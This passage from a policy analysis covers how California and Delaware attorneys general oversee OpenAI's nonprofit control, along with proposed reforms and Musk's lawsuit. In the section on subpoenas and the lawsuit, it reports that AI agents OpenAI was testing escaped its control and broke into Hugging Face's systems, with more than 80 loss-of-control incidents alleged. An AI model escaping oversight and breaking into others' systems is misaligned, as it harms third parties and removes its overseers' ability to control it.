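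Bonta's office should have had better information than the critics. The memorandum's schedule called for at least four meetings with OpenAI Group's senior staff and two with Foundation directors by November 2026. Neither side has to publish what they discuss. State authorities also told OpenAI that California had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Bonta's office confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI in response to a public records request. Aguilar and Bracy reported this on July 22, 2026, a day after OpenAI disclosed the incident that led to the lawsuit, so the investigation had probably begun over something else.

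### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 2, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice had also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The subpoena doesn't mean that Jennings has concluded that OpenAI broke the law or its commitments.

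On November 16, Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

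OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaving agents (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that OpenAI had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

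Bonta describes that cooperation very differently. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If he is right, a year of scheduled meetings did not give the state a reliable view of OpenAI's safety problems. The memorandum entitles Bonta's office to "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, but only in connection with those meetings.

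The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public-nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The lawsuit does not rest mainly on charity law, and Bonta's opening paragraphs mention neither the memorandum nor OpenAI's charitable purpose.

There are practical reasons for that choice. In a charity case, Bonta would have to overcome the protection that the business judgment rule gives the Foundation's directors. The memorandum would not help him much. Its most relevant promise is that OpenAI will continue to take measures to reduce risks from developing and deploying AI, and almost any safety work would count as a measure. The Unfair Competition Law also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Eighty incidents, counted once for each of the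 two defendants, would cost OpenAI only $400,000, but the total could be far higher if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

Suing the Foundation is awkward for a state that is supposed to protect charitable assets, because any money the Foundation pays would come out of those assets. At $2,500 a violation, the loss would probably be small next to $167 billion. The court orders Bonta wants matter more, because they could give the state a say over how OpenAI tests its models. He has asked a judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public.

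The settlement already gives the Safety and Security Committee oversight of model development, but it explicitly mentions a power to halt only for releases. The committee's role in approving or reviewing the tests would be good evidence of whether nonprofit control works, but neither Bonta's opening paragraphs nor Pusateri's reply mentions that role.

The complaint lists eight of Bonta's lawyers, more than the entire charity staff of at least two-thirds of the jurisdictions that Lott and colleagues surveyed. Because he is relying on laws that cover ordinary businesses, he could bring much the same case against an AI lab that has never been controlled by a charity.

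## What would give these offices more money and power, and what are the objections?

Most proposals for stronger oversight would either pay for more staff and experts or stop a charity from giving up control without outside approval. A California ballot initiative would have done both for AI labs such as OpenAI, but it failed in August 2026 for lack of signatures.

### Larger budgets

James Tierney, a former attorney general of Maine, urged attorneys general to "dramatically increase the resources" they devote to charities in *More Resources Needed for State Charities Oversight* (2016). He was responding to the staffing survey by Lott and colleagues, published a month earlier. When a charity office borrows lawyers from other divisions, those lawyers leave other work undone. In 14 jurisdictions, the charity staff belong to a consumer protection division, so charity work competes with fraud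 cases for the same people.

State charity regulators can get extra money from past settlements through the Charities Enforcement and Training Fund, which the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) runs. They can spend it on investigating and litigating charity cases, and on training. A grant could therefore pay for a valuation of an AI company, or for training charity lawyers in how labs raise money. It is less suited to paying permanent staff, because settlement money arrives irregularly.

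Neither Tierney's appeal nor the fund is specific to AI. More money also leaves the law as it is.

### Charging the charity

California has already arranged for OpenAI to pay for part of its own oversight. In October 2025, the California Attorney General signed a memorandum that lets the office hire experts, at its sole discretion, to review any transaction that requires 21 days' notice, such as a change of control. The OpenAI Foundation must repay the reasonable direct costs of the review, including administrative costs.

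The 21 days are also less tight than they sound, because the notice must contain all the material facts and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. OpenAI therefore can't use up the time by withholding documents.

But the clause covers only these reviews. The Foundation doesn't have to pay for the regular meetings, the 2026 safety investigation or the lawsuit that followed. Most of the work of checking whether a lab keeps its promises happens between transactions, and the memorandum provides no money for that work.

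One objection to a broader clause is that it would take more money from a charity in order to protect charitable assets. At OpenAI's scale, the cost would be trivial. Ten million dollars a year, about as much as the governor proposed for California's whole charity registry fund in 2025–26, is roughly 0.006 percent of the Foundation's $167 billion. The same bill could ruin a small nonprofit lab, so a general law would need to tie the charge to the charity's size.

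The bigger risk is that an office might go easy on a charity that pays the office's bills. Repayment of costs carries less of this risk than a voluntary grant, because the Foundation can argue that an invoice is unreasonable but can't refuse to pay just because it dislikes the review.

### Requiring consent

Legislators could model a new law on the rules for nonprofit hospitals. Attorneys general review hospital conversions under either a specific statute or their general authority over charities, and they often check for antitrust problems at the same time, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. If legislators extended California's consent rule for hospitals to AI labs, the state would no longer need to sue to stop a lab from giving up nonprofit control.

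An attorney general with this power can end a deal without refusing it. In 2015, Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, consented to the sale of the Daughters of Charity hospitals to the for-profit chain Prime Healthcare on conditions that included keeping several of the hospitals open for ten years. Prime found the conditions too burdensome and withdrew.

In March 2025, California Assemblymember Diane Papan introduced a blunter measure for AI, AB 501, which Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) described as a ban. It covered "startup venture capital nonprofits" with combined revenue of at least $100 million in any five-year period, a definition that fitted OpenAI without naming it. The bill would have barred them from becoming business corporations or selling assets worth more than $100 million in total. Marcus's *Bill that would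 have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit* reports that Marcus, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, and the law professor Lawrence Lessig signed a petition for the bill.

The bill lasted less than two weeks in that form. On April 3, Papan replaced the whole text with provisions about liens on aircraft, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025). A ban would have been too broad anyway, since a charity sometimes has good reason to sell a business at a fair price, and a consent law could allow such a sale.

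Consent laws, however, give a great deal of discretion to an elected official, who may care more about voters than about the charity's beneficiaries. When Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court over the proposed sale of Hershey Foods in 2002, he was running for governor, and the company's home town strongly opposed the sale. The trust behind the Milton Hershey School dropped the plan to sell. The school's pupils might have been better off with a more diversified endowment, but they had far less political influence than the company's workers and neighbors.

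There are traces of the same local interest in the California memorandum. Its opening clauses credit OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy. In the first numbered promise, OpenAI agrees to keep both its headquarters in California, as far as its directors' duties allow. Hardly any of the charity's beneficiaries gain from the location of its offices. (There is a better reason for the promise too, since it helps keep OpenAI within the state's authority.)

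Rival companies also try to enlist attorneys general. Elon Musk, who runs the competing lab xAI, sought Bonta's permission to sue OpenAI on the state's behalf. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, asked both attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). If attorneys general could veto a restructuring, competitors would have even more reason to lobby them.

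These are reasons to write a consent law carefully, and they apply equally to the present system. Bonta and Jennings negotiated with OpenAI privately, and no statute specified which conditions they could ask for. Legislators could list the grounds for refusing consent, require written reasons and let a court review the decision, which would leave an attorney general less room for favors than a non-objection does.

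### A specialist regulator

A consent law would not give charity offices expertise in AI. *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (Ramarao, 2026) proposed a new state board with its own experts. Poornima Ramarao is the mother of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who died in November 2024. She filed the measure, initiative 25-0032, with the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*. The first version would have let the board reverse conversions as far back as January 2024, but the amended version of January 2026 left reversals to the courts.

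The initiative applied to research charities that convert, or transfer substantial assets to a company, and to the companies that receive the assets. The governor and the attorney general would each have appointed two of the board's seven members, and the secretary of state, controller and treasurer one each. They would have had to choose from a list of at least 30 people certified by a committee of academics, technology-safety specialists and experts in nonprofit law, unless they explained in writing why they went outside it. They could have removed members only for cause. All five officials are elected, so politics would still have mattered, but no single official could have controlled the board.

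The board's powers went well beyond charity law. It would have decided what a promise to "benefit humanity" requires and certified each company's compliance every year. A company would also have needed the board's approval before training a significantly more capable model, and the board would normally have had 90 days to decide. Google and Meta would not have needed this approval. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that a rule slowing only one lab would help its competitors more than the public.

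The provisions on nonprofit control were closer to an attorney general's traditional work. They would have filled several gaps in the 2025 memorandum:

| Subject | California memorandum | Initiative 25-0032 |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up nonprofit control | The Foundation's board decides | A court must approve |
| Notice before a change of control | 21 days | 90 days, plus up to 90 more |
| Foundation directors | At least two must stay off OpenAI Group's board | At least three-quarters must be independent of the company |
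| Penalty for breaking the agreement | None specified | Up to $5 million per violation |

The initiative's biggest change would have been to require the Foundation's directors to get court approval before surrendering control, rather than leaving Bonta's office to sue if they did. The directors would have had to show that the change fitted the mission, served the public and brought in fair value, and that other protections for the mission were adequate.

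Other provisions could have backfired. A nonprofit would have had to give the new board 60 days' notice before "exercising or waiving any veto, consent, or approval right." Read literally, this would have made the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee wait two months before blocking a dangerous release. The section has no exception for emergencies, though the new board could have ordered a halt for up to ten days. The initiative also let one independent director serve on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards, but its definition of an independent director excluded anyone on the company's board, so nobody could have qualified.

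The heaviest sanction was a "Charitable Asset Recapture Fee." A company would have owed it if it gave up nonprofit control without approval, or if it seriously broke its agreement with the state and didn't fix the problem. The fee would have been at least the full market value of the charitable assets, and for OpenAI it could have exceeded $100 billion. The state would have had to spend the money on the original charity's mission.

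The California Legislative Analyst's Office doubted that every provision would survive under the state and federal constitutions. The drafters evidently expected challenges too, since they listed parts of the act that could stand if a court struck down others. One of those parts covered conversions that had already happened. If a court had ruled that the act couldn't apply to them, it would still have applied to future conversions but might not have covered OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization.

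The analyst also warned that companies might change their operations in California, which would affect jobs and tax revenue. OpenAI could not have avoided the act just by moving its headquarters, because $10 million a year in revenue from California was enough to keep a company covered. Future founders could have avoided it more easily by starting a PBC with no charity above it. The initiative also made a company's written public statements about benefiting humanity enforceable, which would have given founders a reason to avoid both the nonprofit form and the promises that usually go with it. That incentive is probably the most serious objection to regulating only former charities.

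The analyst expected the measure to cost the state from millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly more than $100 million. Most of this would have been covered by fees on the regulated organizations, including up to $250,000 a year for certification and an annual charge based on their assets. The state might still have needed to advance tens of millions of dollars before the fees came in.

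The initiative needed 546,651 signatures, according to the California Secretary of State. Hackeling notified county officials on August 14, 2026, that it had fallen short (*Initiative*, 2026), so voters never got to decide on it. A lack of money may have contributed. Ballotpedia put the average cost of a California initiative campaign in 2024 at nearly $8.5 million, and the backers had published an open letter asking Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other rich people for support.

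Initiative 25-0033, which Alexander Oldham filed in December 2025, proposed a seven-member commission inside California's Department of Justice. It would have covered large AI companies that are PBCs as well as nonprofits, so founders could not have avoided it by starting a PBC, though they could have by starting an ordinary corporation. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which companies would have paid through a charge of 1 to 2 percent of their California revenue. Penalties would have started at 5 percent of a company's annual revenue and could have reached 100 percent for uncorrected violations.

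It is unclear whether the measure would have applied to OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Public Benefit Corporations and Nonprofits* (2026) describes the regulated companies as incorporated "under California law," and both the Foundation and OpenAI Group are Delaware corporations.

### Letting other people sue

Courts or legislators could also let more people enforce charity law by giving them standing. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was the biggest test of this idea so far. Musk, who had donated about $38 million, argued that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by becoming a profit-making business. He asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust (Fortune, 2026).

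It was unclear whether a donor could bring such a case. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let Musk go to trial anyway. Her order (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*) relied on *Holt*, in which the California Supreme Court saw no reason to stop others from supplementing the attorney general's power. She also cited a 2005 case in which a court let a donor sue after UCLA failed to hire someone qualified for the professorship in heart and chest surgery that the donor had funded. Musk had given part of his money through intermediaries, but he still had standing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

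After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury's role was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. Musk had three years to sue over a breach of trust. He argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when a Microsoft investment removed the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

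The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, but it exposed a problem for anyone who sues over a gradual restructuring. A donor who sues at the first step may not be able to show much harm, but may miss the deadline by waiting until the harm occurs. California's attorney general has more time, because section 12596 of the state's Government Code allows ten years for such cases.

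The lawsuit also produced evidence that regulators could use. OpenAI's witness testified that after the company created its for-profit arm, it moved all its employees there, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. This testimony supports the petitioners' argument that OpenAI should have notified California's attorney general in 2019, though OpenAI can answer that the nonprofit received equity in return.

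OpenAI called Musk's lawsuit part of a pattern of harassment, and its lawyer William Savitt said Musk was trying to sabotage a competitor. The rivalry is a good reason to be wary of Musk's motives, but it doesn't show that his claims were false. Competitors are among the few people with enough money to take a case like this to trial.

Initiative 25-0032 would have allowed many more plaintiffs than Gonzalez Rogers did. Any California resident could have sued, along with donors, employees and organizations with a related mission. A successful plaintiff would have received between a quarter and half of any money the court awarded, plus legal fees. Losing plaintiffs would have had to pay OpenAI's fees only if their case was frivolous or unreasonable. With penalties of up to $20 million per violation, lawyers would have had a strong incentive to look for violations.

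The initiative included some protection against too many lawsuits. Plaintiffs would have had to give the attorney general and the new board 60 days' notice, and they could not have proceeded if either was already pursuing the same violations. The attorney general could also have blocked a case that would interfere with an investigation. But reading every notice and deciding what to do within two months would have been a lot of work for the charity office's small staff.

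The court in *Holt* worried mainly about harassment by the general public, and much less about the few people who already help run a charity. Legislators could apply that distinction by letting current and former employees sue, but not giving them a share of the penalties. Employees are more likely than donors to see a lab abandon its purpose while there is still time to act.
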